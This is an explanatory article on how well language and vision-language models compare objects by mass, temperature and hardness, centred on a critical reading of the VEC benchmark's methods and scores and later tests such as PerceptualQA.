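# Language Models and Humans on Mass, Temperature and Hardness

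## What the gap is and why mass, temperature and hardness are used to test it

Language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn about the world mainly from text. People also learn about it by lifting, touching and pressing things. Researchers study what difference this makes with simple comparisons. For example, *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on whether a wooden spoon is heavier than a toaster. People can easily answer this without weighing the objects or having read the answer. Most have picked up both objects, or similar ones, and someone who has never held a toaster can still see that it is a bulky metal box and that the spoon is a thin piece of wood.

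The gap is the difference between how well people and models do on questions like this. Its size depends on the model and the property, and a good deal on how the researcher asks the question.

### How the models learn, and how a comparison tests them

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. During training, it receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this for an enormous number of passages. (Some older models are trained similarly to fill in a hidden word in the middle of a sentence.) The model receives only text during this process. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, give the example of a red apple: a model can write that an apple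 is red because "apple" often appears near "red", as it does near "tree", "sweet" and "pie". They conclude that the model does not really know what red means because its words lack grounding, a link to the perception or action that a word refers to. This conclusion is about meaning, so a model without grounding in this sense might still get every comparison right.

Text probably leaves out weight more often than colour. People write "red apple", but hardly anyone writes that a toaster is heavier than a wooden spoon, because every reader already knows it. This habit of leaving out what readers know is called reporting bias. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) traces it mainly to writers' assumption that everyone sees and hears the same things. Some of the missing facts may be recoverable indirectly, for example from shipping weights or from stories in which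 somebody throws a spoon across a kitchen.

A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images as well as text. CLIP, an early and much-used example, learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. It turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when the caption belongs to the picture and less similar when it doesn't. Many later VLMs take a picture and a question and reply in sentences. Images give both kinds of model information about what toasters and spoons look like that text alone does not supply, but they don't provide the experience of picking one up.

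The spoon-and-toaster item is a pairwise comparison, in which the model has to pick which of two objects has more of a property. Guessing between two equally likely answers gets 50% right in the long run, which is the chance level. With three options, it would be 33%. A model can also score 50% without picking at random. If half of the statements in a test are true, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. Scores on small tests also vary by luck. On 100 two-way questions, a guesser gets between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so a score of 56 is little evidence that a model does better than chance.

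### The three quantities and how people sense them

Mass is the amount of material in an object, measured in kilograms. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the British measurement institute, distinguishes it from weight in *What are the differences between mass, weight, force and load?* In scientific use, weight is the force of gravity on an object, measured in newtons. A toaster would have the same mass on the Moon as on Earth, but it would weigh less. In the same place, an object with more mass also weighs more, so a researcher can ask which object is "heavier" and check the answer in kilograms.

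Temperature reflects the average energy of motion of an object's atoms and molecules, according to NIST's introduction *Kelvin*. The scientific Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, which is −273.15 °C. Its steps are the same size as Celsius degrees, so frying oil has a higher temperature than tap water on either scale.

Hardness is more difficult to define than mass or temperature. For metals, it means resistance to plastic deformation, such as a dent that remains after the force is removed. NPL's *Assessing mechanical properties of materials* calls it an unusual property because it is the result of a set measurement procedure and has no definition in fundamental units. In the Vickers test, for example, a technician presses a diamond pyramid into the material with a fixed force and measures the diagonals of the dent. Geologists mostly use the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 (talc)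 to 10 (diamond) by which of them can scratch which. The scale gives only an order, so a mineral at 8 is not twice as hard as one at 4, but an order is enough for a pairwise comparison.

People can judge all three properties with their hands. The review *Experimental protocols used in tactile perception of materials* describes touch in this broad sense as drawing on receptors in the skin, which respond to pressure, vibration and heat exchange, and on signals from muscles and joints about force and resistance. Touch is also active, and people move their hands differently depending on the property they are judging. In *Hand Movements*, Lederman and Klatzky (1987) gave blindfolded adults one object and then three more, and told them to choose whichever of the three best matched the first on a named property, while a video camera recorded their hands. People pressed the object to judge hardness,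 lifted it clear of any support and hefted it to judge weight, and mostly closed a hand around it to judge temperature. Lederman and Klatzky had expected people to judge temperature by just resting a palm on the surface, but closing the hand made sense in hindsight because it brings more skin into contact. The movements were regular enough that the researchers could use statistical analysis to identify from them alone whether someone was matching for hardness, weight or temperature.

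Infants can tell hard from soft by touch at a few months old. *Manual exploration of consistency (soft vs hard) and handedness in infants* describes an experiment in which infants of four to six months explored a cylinder with alternating hard and soft quarters. They mostly pressed the soft quarters and mostly just touched the hard ones. The quarters all looked the same, so the infants could only have been going by feel.

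Each of these sensations reflects the physical quantity only indirectly. The skin senses its own cooling or warming, which is why metal feels colder than wood in the same room, as Ho (2017) explains in *Material recognition based on thermal cues*. The skin also has no receptors that directly measure how far a material gives under pressure, according to *Perceptual judgments for the softness of materials under indentation*.

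### Why researchers chose these three

Li and colleagues say they chose these properties because they have well-established measures and people sense them easily. The measures provide correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, which would be hard to find for "comfortable" or "pleasant to hold". The standards for mass and temperature are very firm. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, as NIST's *SI Units* sets out, and the kelvin by a fixed value of another physical constant. For hardness, the correct answer depends on which test one uses.

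The claim that people sense these properties easily needs further qualification. Lederman and Klatzky's blindfolded participants chose the right match 94% of the time for hardness and 89% for temperature, compared with 33% by guessing. For weight they managed only 65%, the lowest figure for any of the nine properties in the experiment. The experiment deliberately used sets of objects that ranged from easy to difficult, which partly explains the low figure. Accuracy on weight fell from 89% on the easiest set to 44% on the most difficult. People judge weight well when the difference is large, so a toaster and a wooden spoon are a fair test in that respect, unlike two similar mugs.

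A different problem with hardness is that at least some of the questions meant to tap bodily experience test book knowledge instead. One of Li and colleagues' items is whether a pearl is softer than glass. It is on the mineral scale, but nobody could find that out by squeezing a pearl and then a marble. A person who gets the item right has probably read the answer somewhere or worked it out from what scratches what. Li and colleagues concede that their choice of properties gives a biased picture of what people learn through the body. It leaves out stickiness and wetness, for example, which people also feel but for which there are no such convenient tables.

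### Visual and embodied concepts

Li and colleagues sort physical properties into two groups. Visual concepts are those that a learner can pick up by looking, such as colour, shape and size. Embodied concepts are those that people learn through touch, lifting or other bodily contact as well as sight, and mass, temperature and hardness are their three examples. The inspiration for this split was a scheme that Bisk and colleagues had proposed three years earlier, which divides the sources a language learner might draw on into five "world scopes":

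1. a corpus, meaning a limited and often hand-annotated collection of text
2. the Internet, meaning text in bulk
3. perception, which adds sight, hearing and touch
4. embodiment, which adds acting on the world and finding out what happens
5. the social world, which adds other people and one's effects on them

Bisk and colleagues judged that most language research in 2020 was still in the second scope. They illustrate the steps by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with a small corpus might learn little more than that all three words are nouns for things one can hold. Internet text might add that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how the objects compare in size or texture, or how easily they deform. A learner with perception may work out which of them gives more under pressure, but will probably be confused about how much force to use, since people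 treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges. Only a learner that has handled such things can appreciate both that an orange is like a baseball to hold and that, like a banana, it has a peel, squashes and is good to eat. Bisk and colleagues also expect a learner that has only watched and listened to fail on whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make the better frisbee, because it has never thrown one.

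Bisk and colleagues based these predictions on reasoning about what each kind of learner would lack, and did not build the learners to test them. They do offer a useful criterion, that a learner hasn't reached the perception scope if it can succeed at its task without perceiving anything. By that standard, if a model answers the toaster question correctly from text alone, the question did not require perception, even though its subject is physical.

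The two schemes also place their boundaries differently. Bisk and colleagues put touch in the third scope with sight, and say that touch lends meaning to words like "heavy" and "soft". Their fourth scope begins with action. Li and colleagues separate looking from everything else the body does, so their embodied concepts span the third and fourth scopes. Weight would be hard to assign to only one of those scopes, because people mostly find out how heavy a thing is by lifting it.

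Visual and embodied concepts also overlap, because sight carries plenty of information about weight and heat, such as steam or a red glow. *The material-weight illusion disappears or inverts in objects made of two materials* reports that people shown blocks that looked like stone, wood and Styrofoam expected the stone to be heaviest and the Styrofoam lightest. They were wrong only because the experimenters had made all the materials weigh the same. Li and colleagues found similar cues in CLIP. They compared frames from a video of ice heating in a pan with the phrases "a photo of a hot object" and "a photo of a cold object", and the match with "hot" grew stronger as the ice melted. They also compared pictures of things ranging from an elephant down to a feather with phrases for heavy and light objects, and reported that CLIP's image representations reflected the differences in mass. One video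 and a handful of pictures can't establish much about how well this works in general, but they show that images can carry information about embodied concepts.

People can also perceive shape, which is on the visual list, by touch. Lederman and Klatzky's blindfolded participants matched objects for general shape with 87% accuracy.

One way around the difficulty is to sort questions instead of properties. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) separates questions that a camera image can answer from questions about something hidden from the camera, such as how full an opaque bottle is. Questions about the same quantity can then belong to either group. For example, you can see how much milk is in a glass jug, but you have to pick up a carton to tell how much is in it.

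### Four abilities that people call understanding

When someone says that a model does or doesn't understand weight, they could be talking about any of several abilities.

One task is to recall the typical property of an object from its name alone, such as "toaster" or "wooden spoon". A different task is to judge the property of a pictured object, which may not be typical. For example, a toy toaster is light, and a film prop that looks like a boulder may be foam.

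Another task is to rate how a concept is experienced through the body. Psychologists ask people to rate how strongly they experience, say, "velvet" by touch or by sight, and researchers can ask a model for the same ratings. The standard is people's average rating, since no instrument can measure the right answer.

The last is acting suitably on an object, which people begin to do before they feel it. In *Lifting without Seeing*, Buckingham and Goodale (2010) showed people a small or a large object and then had them lift a cube without looking. The cube was the same every time, but the size of the object they had just seen changed how much force they applied with their fingertips. A robot reaching for an egg or a cast-iron pan faces the same problem, and being able to state correctly which is heavier is not enough to set its grip.

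A person can have one of these abilities without another. Plenty of people could tell you that gold is heavier than aluminium without having held a bar of either, and anyone who hefts a sealed parcel learns how heavy it is without learning what it is. The same goes for models. The four VLMs that Zeng and colleagues tested averaged 66.4% on comparisons that the image could settle and 49.8% on comparisons that depended on something hidden, where chance is 50%. So they had some ability to judge what was in view, and it gave them nothing to go on when the answer was out of sight. (A person with only the camera's view would presumably have been guessing too. The difference is that a person can reach out and pick up the bottle.)

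A good score on one ability is therefore weak evidence about the other three, so each needs its own tests. Recall is the simplest to test because it requires only the names of two objects.

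## The VEC benchmark: comparing objects by name

The spoon and the toaster come from VEC (Visual and Embodied Concepts), a benchmark that Li and colleagues presented at a conference in December 2023. Its questions identify objects by name, without pictures. Li and colleagues tested 20 existing models and three that they trained themselves. OPT-175B, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), picked the right material for an object 85% of the time, close to human accuracy, but did no better than chance at picking the heavier of two objects. Models that had learned from captioned pictures did much better on weight, although they were more than a thousand times smaller.

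All of these models are long out of date, but their scores are still worth examining because some of the contrast probably comes from how Li and colleagues turned each model's numbers into answers.

### The items

For mass, Li and colleagues took 56 common objects from Image2Mass, an existing dataset of product photos and weights. The lightest is a red Lego brick at 0.026 lb (12 g) and the heaviest is a drill at 2.664 lb (1.2 kg). They kept pairs that differ by more than 1 lb, so that a person could feel the difference, which gave 654 items. They cite the Weber–Fechner laws to support the 1 lb gap. Those laws are about relative differences, so a fixed gap is an odd way to apply them, but it does no harm here because even in the closest pair the rule allows, about 2.66 lb against 1.66 lb, one object is 60% heavier than the other.

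For temperature, they took 22 objects from a Wikipedia list, such as ice (0 °C) and water vapour (100 °C). They kept only pairs more than 10 °C apart, which gave 422 items. For hardness, they took 25 materials and their Mohs values, also from Wikipedia, and made 1,016 items such as "talc is softer than titanium". They say the two materials always differ enough for people to tell, but give no figure for the gap.

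The count of 1,016 hardness items is puzzling, because 25 materials form only 300 pairs, or 600 if talc–titanium and titanium–talc count separately. The loading script for the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, reads each hardness item as two names and a label for which is harder, so the extra items can't be versions that swap "harder" for "softer". Either the file contains hundreds of exact repeats, or it contains more names than the 25 reported in the paper. Repeats would not bias the average much, but they would make the set look larger than it is. The temperature set must also contain many pairs in both orders, since 22 objects form only 231 pairs.

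The five visual sets come from earlier datasets. Two, size and height, have 500 items each and use the same kind of comparison ("an ant is larger than a bird"). The other three, colour, shape and material, use a simpler task. The model gets one object and two possible values, such as "wood" and "glass" for a guitar, and has to choose one.

### Three ways of getting an answer out of a model

Li and colleagues read the answers from the models' internal numbers instead of asking any model to reply in a sentence. They needed three methods because different types of model produce different kinds of numbers.

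BERT and RoBERTa are trained to fill in hidden words, so Li and colleagues gave them a question such as "Is the water colder than the frying oil?" followed by a blank, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the blank. In their worked example, BERT wrongly gives "no" a higher probability (66.3%) than "yes" (13.1%). Some models lean towards one answer whatever the question, so Li and colleagues estimated this lean and corrected for it.

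OPT and LLaMA predict the next word, so they have no blank to fill. For these models, Li and colleagues wrote each comparison as two opposite sentences and checked which of them had the lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a sentence *s* of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

PPL(*s*) = [ 1/*P*(*w*₁) × 1/*P*(*w*₂) × … × 1/*P*(*w*ₙ) ]^(1/*n*)

where *P*(*w*ₖ) is the probability that the model gave to the *k*-th token after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had 50 equally likely options.

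OPT gives "The water is colder than the frying oil" a perplexity of 87.22 and the same sentence with "hotter" a perplexity of 69.19. The method takes the sentence with the lower perplexity as the model's answer, so here it records the false one. The difference compounds over the sentence. If each of the eight words counts as one token, OPT assigns the false sentence about six times the probability of the true one.

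CLIP can't fill in a blank or give a probability to a sentence. What it can do is turn a phrase into a list of numbers, or vector. Li and colleagues therefore gave it three phrases, "a photo of the water", "a photo of a frying oil" and "a photo of a cold object", and measured how close each of the objects came to the "cold" phrase. The measure was cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

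which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Water scored 0.64 and frying oil 0.17, so CLIP correctly picked water as the colder of the two. CLIP saw no pictures during the test. They could only have helped it through what it had learned in training.

As the example in the diagram shows, OPT has to choose between two adjectives for the same pair of objects, whereas CLIP has to choose between two objects for the same adjective. A single example is no evidence about which type of model is better.

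### The text-only models, and what a score of 50% can mean

Li and colleagues wrote several versions of each question (ten for the comparisons) and averaged the accuracy over them. The table gives these averages, in percent, for the three embodied concepts.

| Model | Parameters | Mass | Temperature | Hardness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 50.35 | 49.67 | 50.20 | 50.07 |
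| OPT | 125 million | 50.00 | 54.53 | 46.16 | 50.23 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 50.05 | 50.90 | 53.03 | 51.33 |
| OPT | 13 billion | 50.14 | 51.85 | 52.38 | 51.46 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 50.21 | 59.83 | 57.33 | 55.79 |
| LLaMA-2 | 7 billion | 54.01 | 56.87 | 55.22 | 55.37 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 7 billion | 52.51 | 61.99 | 55.65 | 56.72 |
| LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 53.38 | 57.54 | 53.01 | 54.64 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 13 billion | 54.13 | 56.68 | 54.12 | 54.98 |
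| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63 million | 65.20 | 60.28 | 59.43 | 61.64 |
| DeCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63 million | 54.95 | 68.58 | 61.10 | 61.54 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 123 million | 73.15 | 65.88 | 69.57 | 69.53 |
| BLIP-base | 138 million | 83.94 | 74.98 | 56.93 | 71.95 |

OPT's mass score rose from 50.00% for the smallest model to 50.21% for the largest, which is 1,400 times bigger. That is a gain of one or two items out of 654. Temperature and hardness scores improved more, but not steadily. The smallest model scored higher on temperature than the two middle ones, and the hardness score fell slightly between 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters.

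LLaMA models averaged around 55%. Li and colleagues conclude that further training on instructions, the step that turns a plain language model into a chat model, improves understanding of both visual and embodied concepts. The evidence for embodied concepts is weak. The 13-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA rose from 52.80% to 55.24% after other researchers trained it into the chat model Vicuna, but the 7-billion-parameter version went from 55.84% to 55.83%. A single model's score typically varied by 3 to 8 points with the wording of the question, so gains of one or two points are hard to interpret.

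OPT's 50% scores on mass are too regular to come from random guessing. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the 654 items would usually score a couple of points above or below 50%, and would get a different score on the next try. The smallest OPT scored exactly 50.00% with all ten wordings.

A fixed preference for one adjective would produce this result. If a model assigns "heavier" the higher probability for every pair, it gets exactly half of the items in a balanced set right. RoBERTa-base also scored exactly 50.00% on temperature with every wording, and the smaller of the first LLaMA models did so on height, which is a visual concept.

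A model with such a preference may have no information about weight, or it may have some that the scoring misses. If "heavier" starts out ten times as probable as "lighter", and the model's information about toasters and spoons shifts the odds threefold in the right direction, the odds become 30 to 1 for "the toaster is heavier than the spoon" and about 3 to 1 for "the spoon is heavier than the toaster". "Heavier" is more probable in both cases, so the model scores 50%. Comparing these two sentences with each other could recover the right answer, because it cancels the preference for the adjective. Li and colleagues describe a correction for such preferences only for the models that fill in blanks.

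Another problem is that one of the ten OPT wordings, as printed in the paper, reverses the comparison. It turns "water is colder than frying oil" into "compared with the water, the frying oil is colder". If Li and colleagues ran it in that form, a model with perfect knowledge would have scored only 90%. The reversal has little effect on scores near 50%, but it might explain much of the spread between wordings in OPT-175B's temperature score.

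Later work on different comparisons gives a reason to think models may contain knowledge that their choices don't reflect. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked them for the length of each river. The models' choices often disagreed with their own figures, and the models would have scored higher by following those figures. The smallest models did barely better than chance on the comparisons, even though their figures ranked the pairs correctly much more often.

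Lehmann and colleagues then looked for what the models were relying on instead. They built a balanced set of questions that independently varied the order of the names, the fame of the two things, their association with words like "longest", and the model's own figures. Name order affected every model's choices more than fame or word association did. One model with 1.7 billion parameters was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these three surface cues predicted the choice better than the model's own figures did. The larger models relied more on their figures, and models of all sizes did so when they could reason in writing before answering.

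This study shows that a model can score near chance on comparisons despite having learned much of the relevant information. It can't establish that OPT had learned which objects were heavier, because none of its ten attributes was mass, temperature or hardness, and its models answered in words instead of through perplexity. Encyclopedias also list the lengths of rivers, but are less likely to list the weight of a spoon.

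### What sixteen examples changed

Li and colleagues also tested some models after giving them 16 solved items. OPT-175B received them in its input, and BERT and RoBERTa received a short round of extra training. Scores rose most on mass, where BERT-base went from 50.35% to 64.72% and BERT-large from 49.97% to 65.47%. They rose less on temperature and hardly at all on hardness, where no BERT or RoBERTa model scored above 53%. OPT-175B also improved, though its average stayed below the 69.53% that the larger CLIP model reached without any examples.

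BERT may have gained 15 points from 16 examples because it already had some knowledge about weight and needed only to learn how to answer. The examples could also have revealed answers to test items. Sixteen pairs can name up to 32 of the 56 objects, and the 1 lb rule makes many objects predictable. Anything over 1.664 lb is the heavier object in every pair it appears in, and anything under 1.026 lb is always the lighter one. A model that learns from one example that the drill is heavy can use that for every other item with the drill. Li and colleagues don't describe any step to keep the example objects out of the test, so both explanations remain possible.

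### CLIP, BLIP and the choice of adjective

The models that had learned from pictures scored clearly higher. In the abstract, Li and colleagues credit them with "human-level understanding of embodied concepts", but in their own comparison the larger CLIP model scored 18.5 points below people.

The scores are uneven in ways that are hard to explain. BLIP, a relative of CLIP, reached 83.94% on mass, the best result on any embodied set, but only 56.93% on hardness, where the larger CLIP got 69.57%. Using size as a proxy for weight does not easily explain BLIP's mass score, because DeCLIP, another relative of CLIP, scored about the same as BLIP on the size questions (76.92% and 76.00%) but got only 54.95% on mass.

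The bigger problem is that CLIP's accuracy depends on the adjective in the prompt. To test CLIP on weight, one can look for the object closer to "a photo of a heavy object" or the one closer to "a photo of a light-weight object". If CLIP understood both phrases, its accuracy would be about the same with either. The smaller CLIP model scored 65.20% with "heavy" and 35.63% with "light-weight", which means it picked the heavier object about 65% of the time with "heavy" and about 64% of the time with "light-weight". Similarly, for hardness it scored 59.43% with "soft" and 44.00% with "hard", so it leaned towards the softer material with either word.

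Li and colleagues reported CLIP's score with the better of two adjectives, but averaged the other models' scores over all their wordings. The smaller CLIP's average over both adjectives is 50.4% on mass and 51.7% on hardness, close to the text-only models' scores.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the words being ambiguous. They searched a large collection of captioned images for the pictures that CLIP matched most closely with each phrase. "A photo of a hard object" mostly brought up difficult study material, with one rock among the top five, and "light-weight" brought up light bulbs and pale colours. That is a good reason to expect poor results with these two phrases. It is also consistent with the "heavy" score reflecting something other than weight, such as a tendency for bulkier products to resemble any phrase of the form "a photo of an object". They report the scores for both adjectives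 only for the smaller CLIP model, so it is unclear how much the problem affects the larger CLIP or BLIP.

The small number of objects also matters more for CLIP than for OPT, because CLIP's method gives each object one similarity score per adjective and so puts all the objects in a single order. A random order gets half of the pairs right on average, but individual random orders vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 7 points for 25 materials and nearly 8 for 22 objects. Having 1,016 or 422 items doesn't reduce this variation, because all of them depend on the same few objects. Choosing the better of two adjectives then raises the score above 50% whether the random order was lucky or unlucky. On hardness, the smaller CLIP's 59.43% and BLIP's 56.93% could easily be luck. The larger CLIP's 69.57% on hardness and BLIP's 74.98% on temperature would be much harder to get by luck.

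An appendix to the paper shows how much the scoring method can matter. In it, Li and colleagues scored BERT the way they scored CLIP, by similarity to an adjective phrase. BERT-base rose from 49.94% to 66.10% on size and from 50.56% to 65.48% on height, overtaking the larger CLIP model on both. BERT-large rose from 49.97% to 57.92% on mass. Li and colleagues say these results are still close to guessing and vary more between wordings than CLIP's do. The averages are indeed close to guessing, since BERT-base fell below 50% on colour and material. But BERT-base's 16-point gain on size, with no change to the model, is as large as most of the differences between models in the main results.

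Scored this way, both BERT models average about 55% on the three embodied sets. The larger CLIP, at 69.53%, and BLIP, at 71.95%, are still well ahead. So learning from pictures probably helped with some of these comparisons, but by less than OPT's 50% on mass would suggest.

### Why material was so much easier

OPT-175B scored 85% on material. Li and colleagues attribute this to word combinations such as "red apple", which a large model learns from text. A small model that they trained only on photo captions scored 81.41% on material, which supports their explanation.

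Model size made little difference to the material scores, however. The smallest OPT model already scored 82.43%, and the 13-billion-parameter model did better than the 175-billion one. Colour scores improved more clearly with size, rising from 70.02% to 83.10%.

The form of the question may matter as much as the subject. For a guitar, OPT only has to assign "wood" a higher probability than "glass" in a sentence about one object, whereas questions about mass require it to compare two objects. OPT-175B scored between 65.71% and 85.49% on the three sets that offer two values for one object, but between 50.21% and 59.83% on the five sets that compare objects. Size and height are visual concepts, but their scores (59.18% and 55.84%) are similar to those for temperature and hardness. The larger CLIP model even did better on all three embodied concepts than on size or height, the opposite of what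 one would expect if the scores depended on whether a concept is visual.

Li and colleagues offer one analysis as evidence of a real difference, but it has the same weakness. They took a BERT model trained on captions and counted, for each object, how often it was right across the different wordings. On material, it was reliably right about some objects. On hardness, nearly every object came out close to 50%, and they conclude that BERT learns visual facts about certain objects but struggles with embodied ones. But the results for size and height, which are also visual, cluster just as tightly around 50%. A model that answered "yes" to every comparison would produce the same cluster, so the pattern is weak evidence of what BERT had learned about hardness.

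The published figures also probably contain an error. For three of the four models trained with pictures, the colour and material columns are identical to two decimals, including the spread between wordings. Two sets of different questions are unlikely to give identical results, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The figures therefore support Li and colleagues' remark that OPT-175B beat CLIP on both colour and material for at most one of the two properties.

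### The same captions with and without pictures

CLIP and OPT differ greatly in size and learned from different text, so pictures are not the only difference between them. To isolate the effect of the pictures, Li and colleagues trained three models from scratch on the captions of YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photos. All three had 63 million parameters and similar designs, and went through the data 32 times. One learned to fill in hidden words, like BERT, and one learned to predict the next word, like GPT. The third learned to match captions with photos, like CLIP, and was the only one that received the photos.

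| Trained on the same captions | Mass | Temperature | Hardness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT type (hidden words) | 50.73 | 49.50 | 50.91 | 50.38 |
| GPT type (next word) | 50.02 | 57.73 | 50.04 | 52.61 |
| CLIP type (captions and photos) | 67.45 | 64.83 | 62.22 | 64.83 |

This comparison is the paper's best evidence that models learn something about embodied concepts from pictures, because it removes the differences in text and size. Captions alone seem to have been enough for material, where the GPT type scored 81.41% and the CLIP type 62.92%, but not for mass.

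Although the experiment matches the training, Li and colleagues still scored each type of model by its own method and chose the better adjective for CLIP. The GPT type scored 50.02% on mass and varied by only 0.05 points between wordings, which looks like another fixed preference. Part of the CLIP type's 12-point lead could therefore come from the scoring. Scoring all three types by similarity to an adjective phrase would have been more informative, but Li and colleagues report this only for ordinary BERT.

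The amount of picture data made surprisingly little difference. The original CLIP models learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced them. Li and colleagues trained their own version on about 15 million pairs. The original model with the same text encoder design averaged 61.64% on the embodied sets, 3 points less than theirs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra picture adds a little knowledge about weight and heat, although the scores are uncertain enough to hide a modest gain.

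*Is Multimodal Vision Supervision Beneficial to Language* (Madasu, 2023) made a similar but more even comparison in the same year. It also trained text-only models on the captions that vision-language models had learned from, but then gave both kinds of model the same extra training on each task and scored them in the same way. The text-only models did better on most tasks. This doesn't contradict VEC's result, because the tasks covered general language skills and everyday reasoning, with no special focus on physical properties. It does suggest that training on pictures gives no general advantage to a model that has to answer in text.

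Two experiments from 2026 repeat the idea with modern methods. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compares models of six sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, each trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Some also received up to 75 billion tokens of data that included images. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same with or without the image data, but the models that received it did consistently better on text questions about spatial reasoning, and their lead grew with model size.

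*More Than Seeing* (2026) compares controlled training with and without visual content, and also finds that visual content helps with spatial questions in plain text. The gains lasted best for locating things, navigation and planning. They were less consistent for physical commonsense, the category closest to VEC's embodied sets. If the result of VEC's caption experiment were a general rule, we would expect physical knowledge to show some of the clearest gains. So far, images seem to improve text answers about location more reliably than answers about physical properties.

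### Copying CLIP's knowledge into a text model

Li and colleagues tried to transfer whatever CLIP had learned about weight and heat from pictures to a model that never sees any. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The student was the small GPT-type model they trained on captions, and the teacher was CLIP's text encoder.

In the most common form of distillation, the student imitates the probabilities the teacher gives each word. Li and colleagues first tried this with BERT as the student and Oscar, an older vision-language model, as the teacher. BERT still scored about 50%. They took this as a sign that imitating word probabilities doesn't work. But their test might have missed an improvement, because it used yes/no questions, on which ordinary BERT scored about 50% for every concept in the benchmark.

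For CLIP, they had the student imitate the teacher's internal activity instead. When a caption goes through either model, each unit in the last layer produces one number per token, and this series of numbers is the unit's activation pattern. The method compares the student's collection of patterns with the teacher's through a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean *k*(*S*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ′) + mean *k*(*T*ⱼ, *T*ⱼ′) − 2 × mean *k*(*S*ᵢ, *T*ⱼ)

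Here *S*ᵢ and *T*ⱼ are the patterns of single units in the student and the teacher, and *k*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*)² measures how strongly two patterns overlap. The three terms are the average overlap within the student, within the teacher and between the two. The result is zero when the two collections have the same overall statistics, so no unit in the student has to match a particular unit in the teacher. Training reduced the sum of the student's ordinary next-word loss and 20 times this quantity.

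With the smaller CLIP as teacher, the student's average on the three embodied sets rose only from 52.61% to 52.96%. With the larger CLIP, it rose to 55.99%, a gain of 3.38 points. Li and colleagues call this comparable to the 4.46 points that OPT gained from a 134-fold increase in size, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

This sounds more impressive than it is, because increasing OPT's size had improved its scores so little. The student's mass score rose from 50.02% to 54.27%, but the new score varied by 5.20 points between wordings, which is more than the gain. The student also stayed 13.5 points below its teacher. If the student had a fixed preference for one adjective before distillation, even a slight weakening of that preference would raise its score, whether or not it had learned anything about the weight of objects. The gains on temperature (57.73% to 60.78%) and hardness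 (50.04% to 52.91%) make it a little more likely that the student learned something useful from CLIP.

### Newer models

The newest models Li and colleagues tested were the LLaMA-2 family, and nobody seems to have published VEC scores for later models. A rerun would now be simple, since current models can answer the question in words. It would need to present every pair in both orders and with both adjectives, and report how often the four answers agree. Researchers have mostly written new questions instead, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did to compare 30 models.

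## Text questions put to larger and newer models

On VEC's mass questions, OPT scored about 50% at every size. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested later models, most of them from 2024, on questions about the senses, with very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90% of the touch questions correctly, compared with 88% for people. Even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than OPT-175B, got 61.5%, where guessing would get 25%.

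The near-chance scores on named objects did not recur in stronger models, at least for questions about familiar things. Part of the improvement may come from the change of test, because the later models answered in words, which avoids the scoring problems that probably lowered OPT's scores.

### Questions about touch

The test, PerceptualQA, has 1,400 questions with four options each: 1,000 on sight and 100 each on hearing, touch, taste and smell. One touch question is "Which fruit has the roughest skin?", with persimmon, banana, pear and pineapple as the options. Others concern hardness, weight, temperature, elasticity, thickness and stickiness. Yang and colleagues don't report separate scores for these properties, and if the questions were spread evenly, each property would have only about 14. The touch score is therefore a rough average across mass, temperature, hardness and other properties.

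The researchers wanted questions that people can answer by imagining the experience, but whose answers people rarely write down. They generated candidates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, discarded most of them, and wrote most of the final questions by hand. Every model answered each question twice, with the options in a different order each time. The table gives average accuracy in percent for some of the 24 models.

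| Model | Parameters | Touch | All non-visual | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 7 billion | 38.00 | 52.38 | 32.60 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 61.50 | 71.38 | 38.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 61.00 | 72.25 | 39.05 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 77.50 | 84.38 | 49.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 80.50 | 85.75 | 54.55 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 72.50 | 80.00 | 40.65 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 73.50 | 81.63 | 44.90 |
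| Qwen2-Instruct | 7 billion | 68.00 | 77.88 | 35.80 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 72 billion | 84.00 | 86.25 | 52.75 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 86.00 | 91.00 | 59.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 90.00 | 91.63 | 60.00 |
| People | – | 88.00 | 88.00 | 85.20 |

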